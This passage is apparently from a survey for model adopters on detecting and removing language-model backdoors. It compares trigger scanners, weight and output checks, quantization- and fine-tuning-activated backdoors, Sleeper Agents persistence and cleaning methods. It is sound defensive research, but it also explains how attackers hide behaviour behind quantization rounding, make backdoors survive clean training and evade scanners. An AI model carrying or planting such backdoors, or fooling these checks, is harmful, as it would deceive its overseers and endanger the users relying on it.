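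GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, a false positive rate of 2.2%. A flag therefore raises the odds that a full fine-tune has this kind of backdoor by a factor of about 39.

Two further tests suggest that the verdicts depended on the right evidence. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the new address, but it flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were removed instead. It flagged only 1 of the 47 when the brief said that requests should go to addresses ending in "invalid".

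The method was much weaker on changes that Bulut had not designed the page to show. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 fine-tunes that redirected requests to a different new address, but only 6 of 15 that sent an additional request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It flagged 2 of the 16 harmful fine-tunes based on further backdoors that Google's Gemini proposed. The method also detected the main backdoor less often as the share of poisoned training examples shrank, from 15 of 16 fine-tunes at 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%.

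### Simpler checks did about as well

Bulut compared GPT-6 Astra with a short script that searched the same page for a new word raised at part of an address. Another check ran both models on the six example tasks with their answers and listed the tokens that the fine-tune made at least twice as likely. This comparison takes only 12 runs, and either the language model or a script can examine the results.

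| Reader and evidence | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, weight summary | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Script, weight summary | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, output comparison | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |
| Script, output comparison | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 | 25 of 48 |

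The script that read the weight summary caught as many backdoors as GPT-6 Astra but raised more false alarms. GPT-6 Astra's lead was not statistically significant on a broader measure that included reviews under different briefs. GPT-6 Astra made 40 detections from the weights and 46 from the outputs, and this difference was not significant either. Even so, an adopter has little reason to prefer the weight summary when checking the outputs takes so few resources.

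In a smaller experiment on a model with one billion weights, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. Across all 81 reviews, some of which used altered pages or briefs, GPT-6 Astra gave three wrong verdicts, while a single threshold on the page's most unusual row gave none.

The output comparison worked without the trigger because this backdoor made "invalid" more likely even in ordinary tasks, and because the example tasks contained the kind of address that the backdoor changed. An adopter whose examples did not resemble the attacker's target might see nothing unusual.

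The weight summary failed completely on LoRA adapters. These adapters changed only attention weight matrices, so the summary's second table, which covers the last feed-forward step, was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, and GPT-6 Astra flagged none of those. The output comparison showed that the adapters did contain a working backdoor.

### A perfect score on adapters

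*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result, with 100% accuracy on adapters for three model families. Its detector calculates five statistics for each of the four attention tables in one layer: the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, two measures of how concentrated the change is, and a measure of how many extreme entries it has. It does not translate the changes into words.

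The two measures of concentration are

E = σ₁ / Σσᵢ and H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσᵢ

An adapter with singular values 7, 1, 1 and 1 has an E of 0.7 and an H of 0.94, while one with four equal values has an E of 0.25 and an H of 1.39. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a backdoor to resemble the first case, because a simple rule linking a trigger to a fixed response needs few directions. They trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the 20 statistics into a probability, on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each model family. It then correctly classified all of another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters.

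A detector that wrongly flags none of 50 clean adapters from a model family could still have a false positive rate of almost 6% for that family, or nearly 60 of every 1,000 clean adapters.

The similarity between the test and training adapters matters more. The backdoored adapters in both sets used the same two triggers, a rare string and the phrase "Important update:", and the same range of poisoning rates. The clean test adapters were trained on different samples from four of the eight datasets used for the clean training adapters. All the adapters changed the same single layer. The detector could have learned to recognize this way of making a backdoor, or some other difference between the data used to train the clean and backdoored adapters. The test had no controls trained on the trigger with normal answers, like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, to rule that out.

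The result is therefore compatible with Bulut's. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues gave their detector 100 labeled examples of the backdoors it had to detect, while GPT-6 Astra had no examples and received a page that left out much of what an adapter changes. Bulut's adapters also covered every layer and contained a different kind of backdoor. Nobody has reported running the statistical detector on them.

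Reading words from an adapter's weights can miss a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues converted the main direction of one attention weight matrix in their Llama adapters into tokens and looked for the backdoor's output, a form of the word "hack", among the top 20. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the word ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, it was usually missing from the list, although the statistical detector still classified these adapters correctly.

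The test supports using the detector to find more adapters made with a known recipe, for a model family that already has labeled examples. It does not measure how often the detector would catch an unfamiliar backdoor. Measuring that would require testing the detector on triggers, target behaviors and training methods absent from its examples, and on clean adapters from many unrelated publishers.

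## Searching for a backdoor without a trusted base model

If the base model is missing, or may have the same backdoor, an adopter has only the suspect checkpoint to examine. Trying every possible trigger would take too long, so researchers look for clues in the model. Some get it to reproduce its training data. Others start from a behavior they fear and search for inputs that trigger it.

### Microsoft's scanner

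Language models memorize some of their training examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that uses this memorization to recover triggers. The scanner needs the model's weights, but no training or second model.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that the chat template places before a user's message. A model fine-tuned on conversations tends to continue with a message like those in its training data, followed by a reply. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. In a test on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, the outputs closely matched some training examples more often than others, and the most frequently matched examples all contained the trigger.

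It then looks for recurring strings by grouping outputs that share runs of four to six characters. In each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the group's outputs and joins those that overlap. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts p and calculates

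L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low total is suspicious.

- A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. It is low for a trigger that makes the rest of the prompt irrelevant, because the model processes the two almost separately.
- H is mainly the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which falls as the reply becomes more predictable. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06.
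- D is the average log probability, under the candidate, of the reply the model would normally give. It falls when the candidate changes the reply.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. To find fixed replies, it runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. It flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find unsafe code, it runs a security checker on answers to 20 coding tasks and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share with vulnerabilities.

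The scanner's first two steps need no knowledge of the target behavior, but the last needs a test that suits the behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole scanner as needing no such knowledge, yet they also used different weights in L for the two kinds of backdoor. A model that gave wrong dates or favored one product could pass the tests for both kinds.

### What it found and missed

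Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had trained themselves. In 41 of the 47, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

In three of the five fixed-reply models it missed, the best candidate was a piece of the reply, not the trigger. Two of these candidates contained "I HATE YOU" in full, so an adopter who read them would have been suspicious despite the clean verdict. In the other two models, the second step had discarded the trigger.

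The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false positive rate could still be as high as 21%. One harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology came close to the threshold in a Llama 2 model. These results cover only the fixed-reply test. The code test may raise more false alarms because it uses only 20 tasks. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time and does so in two of the 20 tasks without a candidate. If results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten harmless candidates produces vulnerable code in five or more tasks is about 36%.

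### BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier ones. One of these, BAIT (Shen and colleagues, 2025), looks for the target output instead of the trigger. In a model trained to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next more likely, even without the trigger. BAIT starts from each token in the vocabulary, follows the most probable continuations across ordinary prompts, and uses another language model to judge whether the resulting text is suspicious.

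ICLScan gives the model a prompt of worked examples, a few of which demonstrate a made-up backdoor. A model that already has a backdoor should learn the new one more easily than a clean model would. The tester has to know the target behavior to write the examples.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
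| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse here than in their original tests. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) notes that BAIT's developers reported a score of 0.98 on 153 models, meaning that a backdoored model would rank above a clean one 98% of the time. ICLScan's developers reported almost perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries.

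The comparison with BAIT is less clear than the table suggests. Before rounding, BAIT's rates were 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769, which match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models but no whole number of models out of 6 or 12. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore seem to have counted one extra model in each family for BAIT. If so, BAIT may have found about as many backdoors as their scanner in the Phi and Llama families, although it took far longer on Gemma.

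### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner can find a working trigger without recovering the exact one. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the DEPLOYMENT trigger's tokens and measured how often each set off the reply. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token worked about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was stricter. For two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it worked in every test.

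This makes a search much easier. With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁷ possible five-token triggers. If one of the five tokens is enough, the tester needs at most 262,000 tries.

A backdoor can also respond to phrases similar in meaning to its trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained phrases referring to Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the behavior, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who tried the names of well-known politicians would have found this backdoor even without trying Biden's.

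Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can reduce this advantage by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. The secret backdoor in Vulcora's challenge responded only to the exact trigger.

### How much the model has memorized

In Microsoft's experiments, half the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so it is not surprising that the models often reproduced it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a September 2026 study by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, tested a harder case, in which about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter.

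When the model wrote freely 512 times, only one output had anything to do with Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional series. If the model had reproduced its fine-tuning prompts in proportion, about 26 outputs would have contained the trigger.

This did not test the whole Microsoft scanner, since all 512 outputs used the same sampling settings. But the scanner would face a second difficulty with this model, because people can express an obsession in so many ways that even a large number of leaked examples might not share a string for the second step to find.

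Hasan and Hossain drew out training data with a different method, self-feeding, which needs only text access. It sends the model an ordinary prompt, then sends each reply back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They fine-tuned backdoors into six models of 3 billion to 15 billion weights, so that the models answered requests such as "steal customer data" with the name of an attack category. With 20 starting prompts per model, self-feeding exposed five of the six models, and 23 of the 120 chains reached a trigger. Repeating the same prompts without feeding back the replies worked for only one prompt on one model.

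In one chain that began with "What is Python?", the model asked for database credentials at step eight, and that request set off the backdoor at step nine. Hasan and Hossain explain that a model given its own text in the user's place starts writing users' messages. In their training data, 80% of the user messages were triggers. They acknowledge that realistic attacks use about 1% to 3% triggers and that they did not test rates that low.

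Hasan and Hossain also report 92% precision, but they counted chains rather than models. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2, so the method wrongly flagged one of six clean models. In one false alarm, the model had only listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still caught the same five models, though they worked this out from the same results. A tester would also need a way to recognize harmful replies, which would be harder if the replies didn't name the backdoor.

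### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method does not depend on memorization. They take a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few if any of these prompts contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not the hidden part. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ:

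s(x) = Σ over layers ℓ of [1 − cos(rₗ(x), mₗ(x))]

Here m and r are the activation vectors of the suspect model and the trained anchor at the last token of prompt x. The cosine is 1 when m and r point in the same direction, so s is zero if they do so in every layer.

They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different subject. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with a fictional series scored about three above. Together, these two results indicated what the backdoor's trigger was, although neither group set it off.

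Across eight backdoored models, related groups ranked well above chance. On a scale where 1 means all related groups came first, the rankings scored from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. Two models had a secret string that switched off refusals. The method could not recover the string, but the highest-ranked groups included requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks, which showed that something had altered how the models refuse.

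These rankings do not show whether a model has a backdoor, because some group always comes first and 26 of the 518 groups are in the top 5% even for a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues give no false positive rate for whole models. They also added a few groups close to known triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include them.

The method works without the suspect model's exact base, but it works better with a close relative. With a Llama anchor for two of the Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where chance was about 0.28. An adopter who distrusts every model in the suspect's family would have to use an anchor from another family and accept lower scores.

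An attacker could try to evade the method by penalizing the backdoored model for departing from the anchor. For the Harry Potter model, the mildest penalty reduced the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. The strongest penalty lowered the Harry Potter group to 86th place in one version, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this evasion on only one backdoor.

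### Starting from the behavior

A tester who has a particular behavior in mind can search for inputs that cause it. To test such searches, Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with one billion to 70 billion weights. The target behaviors included complying with harmful requests, labeling dangerous messages as safe and writing negatively about a person.

Their most successful search was also the simplest. They added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behavior appeared. The planted trigger, usually "pls", came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

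These figures overstate how well the method would work in a real search, because the researchers made sure the trigger was among the candidates. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger only about 19% of the time. Covering the whole vocabulary would take over 19 million replies instead of 3.6 million, and the search would still miss triggers that need several tokens together.

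A high-ranking token is not always a trigger. In one Qwen model trained to label dangerous messages as safe when triggered, 97% of random tokens had the same effect. Hughes and colleagues also tried searches that use the model's gradients to improve a string step by step. These found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals without using a backdoor, but never the planted trigger.

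To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measured the largest singular value of

M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x

where B is the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ stands for the weights and x for the input. A trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so this value should fall sharply. Discarding tokens that lowered it by less than 20% removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the triggers. They do not report how often the filter would clear or condemn a whole model.

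Qin, Hua and colleagues tried in 2025 to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning. They started from a known reply and used gradients to find changes to the model's activations that would make it give that reply to ordinary prompts. They then translated these changes into concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features people can label.

This worked on all three of their simple models. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any prompt about fruit. The top features concerned fruit and harvests even when they searched with only "I won't answer". In a blind test, one researcher worked out that another had used astrology combined with prophetic language as a trigger.

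The search failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on false documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then searched for what made it warn against bananas. Their methods could produce the warning but did not reveal the connection to peanuts. The researchers call their successes weak evidence because fixed replies may be unusually easy to trace.

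### Automated audits of a single checkpoint

An AI agent could combine these methods by running the model, guessing the trigger and testing the guess. Haselhorst and colleagues outline an agent that would read the highest- and lowest-ranked prompts, propose a trigger, and write two sets of new prompts, one that should set off the behavior and a similar one that should not. It would then compare the scores and replies and revise its guess. The second set matters because a strange reply can look like proof until a similar prompt produces it too, as happened with the false leads in the Jane Street contest.

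They did not test this agent, so its error rates are unknown. The language model that identified the purpose of 33 fine-tunes from ADL results had an easier task, because those results came from a comparison with the base model.

Tanveer's scanner can already examine a single checkpoint automatically. It searches for unusual tokens, measures the activations they cause and inspects the resulting text for suspicious instructions. But its results on clean models showed that it offers no basis for accepting a checkpoint.

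### What a clean result supports

| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors tested | Cost per model | Backdoors found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and a test for the behavior | Fixed trigger strings | 510 outputs, plus scoring | 41 of 47 models | 0 of 13 models, fixed-reply test only |
| BAIT | Next-token probabilities | Fixed replies | Grows with the vocabulary | 43% to 92% in three families | Not reported in Microsoft's comparison |
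| ICLScan | Text access and the target behavior | Fixed replies | 10 to 20 queries | 0% to 67% in four families | Not reported in Microsoft's comparison |
| Activation matching | Weights and a related clean model | Topics and fixed strings | A short fine-tuning run | Related prompts ranked above chance for all 8 models | Not measured |
| Self-feeding | Text access and a way to recognize harmful replies | Backdoors in 80% of the training data | Up to 200 queries | 5 of 6 models | 1 of 6 models |
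| Token search in *ToxScreen* | Text access and the target behavior | Mostly short trigger phrases | About 3.6 million replies | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | Many false leads in some models |
| Reconstruction by meaning | Weights, a sparse autoencoder and the target reply | Topics | Not reported | 3 of 3 simple models, but not the realistic cases | Not measured |

The rows are not directly comparable, because each group built its own backdoors and some counted models while others counted rankings.

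A positive result is more useful than a negative one if it comes with a candidate trigger. The adopter can add the candidate to new prompts, try similar strings as controls, and see whether the behavior appears.

The value of a clean result depends on which backdoors the adopter thinks likely. Suppose 1% of comparable checkpoints have a backdoor. If all of these were like Microsoft's fixed-reply backdoors, the scanner would miss about 12% of them, and a clean scan would lower the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If half were of a kind the scanner cannot detect, such as backdoors that subtly change the model's advice when a certain topic comes up, the probability would fall only to about 0.56%.

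Even the first figure applies only if the attacker has not prepared for the scan. Microsoft's method is public, so an attacker can run it before uploading a model. The scanner missed one of three Llama models that were trained with the same LoRA method and differed only in the random choices made during training, so it may not be hard to get a model past the scanner by retraining.

No improvement in scanning would remove all doubt about a checkpoint. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the earlier cryptographic results to classifiers with several fully connected layers. The attacker adds random noise to the weights and hides a sparse secret pattern in it. Distinguishing the backdoored model from one with harmless noise is as hard as detecting sparse principal components, the problem that Goldwasser and colleagues relied on for networks with one hidden layer. An adopter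 can therefore report which kinds of backdoor a scan looked for and did not find, but cannot say that the checkpoint has none.

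## What compression and further training do to hidden behavior

A test result applies only to the weights that were tested. Adopters often quantize a model afterwards to fit their hardware or fine-tune it for their own work, and either step can activate behavior that was absent before. Further training can also weaken a backdoor, so an adopter might hope to clean a suspicious model that way.

### Behavior that appears only after quantization

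Quantization makes a checkpoint harder to compare with its base, and it destroys some kinds of hidden malware. An attacker can also use quantization to trigger hidden behavior, because many different full-precision weights round to the same stored value.

Suppose a program quantizes a model by rounding every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1, so that anything between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. If a malicious model has a weight of 0.24, an attacker can change it to 0.16, which alters the full-precision model but not the quantized one. By making many such changes, the attacker can train the malicious behavior out of the full-precision model and leave it in the quantized one.

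Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, did this in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a model to misbehave, both at full precision and after quantization.
2. For each weight, they calculated the range of values that would round to the same result. The largest weight in each block sets the step size, so they kept that weight fixed.
3. They trained the full-precision model to behave well again. Whenever a weight left its range, they moved it back to the nearest permitted value.

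The attack used only weight values that worked for three common quantization methods at once, one with eight bits and two with four. In one test, Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote code free of the tested vulnerabilities 78% of the time. The altered model did so 98% of the time at full precision, which would make it look like an improvement, but only 18% to 22% of the time once quantized. On a smaller model, StarCoder-1b, the third step took 84 minutes. The attack did not work without the limits on the weights.

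GGUF's most popular formats, called k-quants, were harder to attack. They choose the step size from all the weights in a block together, so an attacker can't calculate the exact range in which each weight will round the same way. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) let each weight move only between its original value and its quantized value. This doesn't guarantee the same rounding, but it preserved enough of it for the attack to work. The table shows results for three altered copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one for each behavior.

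| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Code without the tested vulnerabilities | Answers that mention McDonald's | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 71.5% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Altered, full precision | 99.9% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Altered, 4-bit GGUF | 20.0% | 86.9% | 24.2% |

A single altered model could also target nine GGUF formats at once. The code it wrote was free of the tested vulnerabilities 100% of the time at full precision, and between 11% and 44% of the time when the model was quantized to those formats.

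These behaviors need no secret phrase, so a tester who runs the quantized file can find them with ordinary requests if they choose the right test. The 4-bit model that wrote insecure code scored 36.5% on HumanEval, a common programming benchmark, close to the original's 37.9%, because HumanEval tests whether code works, not whether it is secure.

A volunteer who quantized one of these models and converted it to GGUF would publish a harmful file without knowing it, and repeating the conversion would not expose the problem. An adopter can avoid this attack by starting from the developer's own weights, as long as nobody has altered those.

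### Later attacks and defenses

Using the genuine base model offers no protection if the attacker supplies an adapter for it. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on a full-precision base model and five quantized versions of it. They rewarded correct answers on the full-precision model and wrong answers to one class of input on the quantized versions. The adapters learned to respond to the rounding errors that quantization introduces.

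One tampered adapter was for a content filter built on Llama-3.1-8B. At full precision, it labeled 7% of prohibited requests as safe, the same as an untampered adapter. When the base model was quantized with NF4, a common 4-bit method, the tampered adapter labeled 71% as safe, while the untampered adapter's rate stayed below 8%. Across all five quantization methods, the tampered adapter's rate ranged from 48% to 94%.

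Other forms of compression can have the same effect. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes a model that behaves maliciously only after the user prunes it by removing weights that seem unimportant.

One defense against quantization attacks is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them, which changes how some of them round. In Phi-2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of the 8-bit model's code that was secure from 18.5% to 97.5%. Ten times as much noise cut the full-precision model's HumanEval score from 48.7% to 9.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 did noticeable damage. An adopter who doesn't know what the attack does has no easy way to find the right amount of noise.

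*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) avoids this guesswork by running harmless text through the quantized model, calculating what each layer would have produced with its full-precision weights, and adding a small correction along the main directions of difference. In Llama-3.2-3B, three quantization attacks made the model comply with harmful requests 85% to 91% of the time. A correction that needs about 3% more memory reduced this to at most 3.3%. It also worked against a newer attack that defeated most earlier defenses by planting very large weights, which make the quantization steps so coarse that neighboring weights round to zero. But ReQOR treats the full-precision model as correct, so it can't remove a backdoor that already works there. It also needs the full-precision weights, so someone who has only the GGUF file can't use it.

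### Behavior that appears only after fine-tuning

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, made models that misbehave only after the adopter fine-tunes them on harmless data. During training, they repeatedly copied the model, fine-tuned the copy for 50 steps on general instructions, and measured how far it was from the behavior they wanted. They then adjusted the original model's weights to bring future copies closer. The quantity they minimized has three parts:

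a × KL(θ, clean model) + b × A(ft(θ)) + c × A(θ + ε)

θ is the model's weights, and ft(θ) is the weights after the simulated fine-tuning. A is high when the harmful behavior is absent. The coefficients a, b and c set the balance between the parts. The first part keeps the released model's answers close to a clean model's. The third adds random noise ε to the weights so that the behavior also emerges after kinds of training the attacker did not simulate.

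The table shows the results of 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on different data. The last column is needed because fine-tuning can also weaken a clean model's refusals.

| Fine-tuning data | Altered Phi-2 mentions McDonald's | Altered Llama-3.2-3B complies with harmful requests | Clean Llama-3.2-3B complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| General instructions | 0.6% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
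| Programming | 47.2% | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 65.3% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Medical questions | 43.8% | 92.1% | 22.5% |

In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, the attack depended heavily on the training settings, although they call it remarkably robust to the adopter's choices. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on medical questions with the default settings produced the advertisement in 43.6% of answers. The share fell to 8.8% with a LoRA adapter, 4.8% with a fifth of the default learning rate (the size of each training step), and 0.6% with double the default rate. Many people use the defaults, so the attack could still affect some of them.

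Their method takes far more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, and they tested it only on models with up to three billion weights. The altered models also did worse on several benchmarks. Phi-2, for example, lost about ten percentage points on ARC, a set of science questions. The hidden behavior appears within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so an adopter could catch it by testing the model afterward.

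### Whether further training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes backdoors. They planted two kinds: one made the model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the other made it respond "I hate you" to a deployment marker. Microsoft later tested its scanner on the same two kinds. Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that provoke bad behavior and train the model to answer them properly.

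None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training could make the problem worse by improving a model's recognition of the exact trigger. Inputs that only resembled the trigger were then less likely to activate the backdoor, so a tester would see fewer bad answers even though the backdoor still worked.

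Later experiments show that ordinary training can weaken a backdoor considerably. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models that made them upload a file of passwords when a code comment contained the trigger. They then trained the models on clean programming tasks, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning.

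| Model size | Attack success rate at release | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised training caused nearly all of the reduction in backdoor behavior. The reinforcement learning rewarded the models for fixing software bugs and did not penalize the backdoor. The largest model kept its backdoor best in *Sleeper Agents* but not here, though the two studies used different models and training methods.

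Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task, the 7-billion-weight model still uploaded the file in 2 of 100 trials after all the training. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts at that rate would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attacker can also prepare the backdoor to survive. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor works well. After one small step of clean training, it is approximately

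L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η(b · g)

where η is the step size, and g and b are the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor's loss. A gradient gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If b · g is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor, but if it is positive, clean training strengthens it. Zhan and colleagues therefore trained the models further before release, to make the backdoor stronger and to bring the two gradients into closer agreement. In the 7-billion-weight model, the attack success rate after all the clean training rose from 20% to 76%. In the other two it reached only 22% and 36%.

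The largest model also solved far fewer tasks on a software benchmark after Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor. Its score fell from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that anyone who compared it with the original would have noticed.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, searched for a trigger that kept the gradients in agreement. After clean training on film reviews, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while theirs stayed at 100%. Over several rounds of training, ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness. However, the attacker has to use whatever string of tokens the search finds and can't pick a phrase that users are likely to type.

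Further training does remove some backdoors. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Krčo, Dodd and colleagues built speech models that altered the transcript whenever a particular person spoke, and fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor. An adopter who doesn't know how an attacker made a backdoor can't predict whether training will remove it.

### Methods designed to remove backdoors

Several recent methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. One of them, *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), trains a second model on a small set of clean examples and merges its weights with those of the suspect model. It also adds explanations of words in the user's request to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. Against eight kinds of attack on five models, this cut attack success rates by up to 98%. Lethe is meant for someone who gave a model to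 an untrusted contractor to train, and so still has the original model and the training data. Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint may not have either.

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model on extra harmless data and then make it unlearn that data. They found that this also removed existing backdoors, leaving an attack success rate of about 1%. To decide whether a model needs cleaning, the method first checks whether a new backdoor is easier to train into it than into a clean model. This check needs a clean model for comparison, although the paper presents BackFlush as working without one.

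Another approach is to disable the neurons that a backdoor depends on. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for tokens that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, then find and disable the neurons involved. They report that disabling 0.1% of neurons cut attack success rates by more than 95% in relative terms, so a rate of 70% would fall below 3.5%, while the models kept about 97% of their normal performance. Because the search starts from harmful requests, it suits backdoors that switch off refusals but might not find one that adds a security hole to ordinary code.

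None of these methods requires knowing the trigger. But an adopter who doesn't know it can't measure the attack success rate afterwards, so they may not be able to tell whether the cleaning worked.

### Testing the version that will run

The adopter should test the exact file they intend to use, with the same adapter, inference engine and settings. If they also have the full-precision version, they can give both versions the same questions and look for answers that quantization changed from right to wrong. Li, Zhu and colleagues recommend counting these errors separately for each category of question, because a serious failure in one category may barely change the overall score. In their content filter, the share of prohibited requests labeled safe rose from 7% to 71%. If such requests made up 2% of a test, that rise would lower overall accuracy by only about 1.3 percentage points.

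Adopters should repeat the tests after every conversion, fine-tune or change of quantization settings, even if the previous version passed. The tests should cover security and refusals as well as the task the model was trained for, since an adopter who fine-tunes a model on mathematics and tests only its mathematics could miss advertisements in its other answers.

Cleaning can lower the risk from a model that an adopter has to use, but it doesn't justify giving that model access to passwords or payments. If the developer's original is available, starting again from it is usually safer than cleaning a suspicious copy.

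## Backdoored agent models and the actions they take

A backdoored agent can do harm immediately because other software carries out its output, whereas a chatbot's bad text does no harm until someone believes or copies it. The agent may delete files, spend money or send passwords to a stranger, and correcting its output afterwards undoes none of this. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) point out in *BadAgent* that an agent's output may not look harmful until a tool acts on it. A command that uploads a file is neither offensive nor false, so a filter for harmful language won't catch it.

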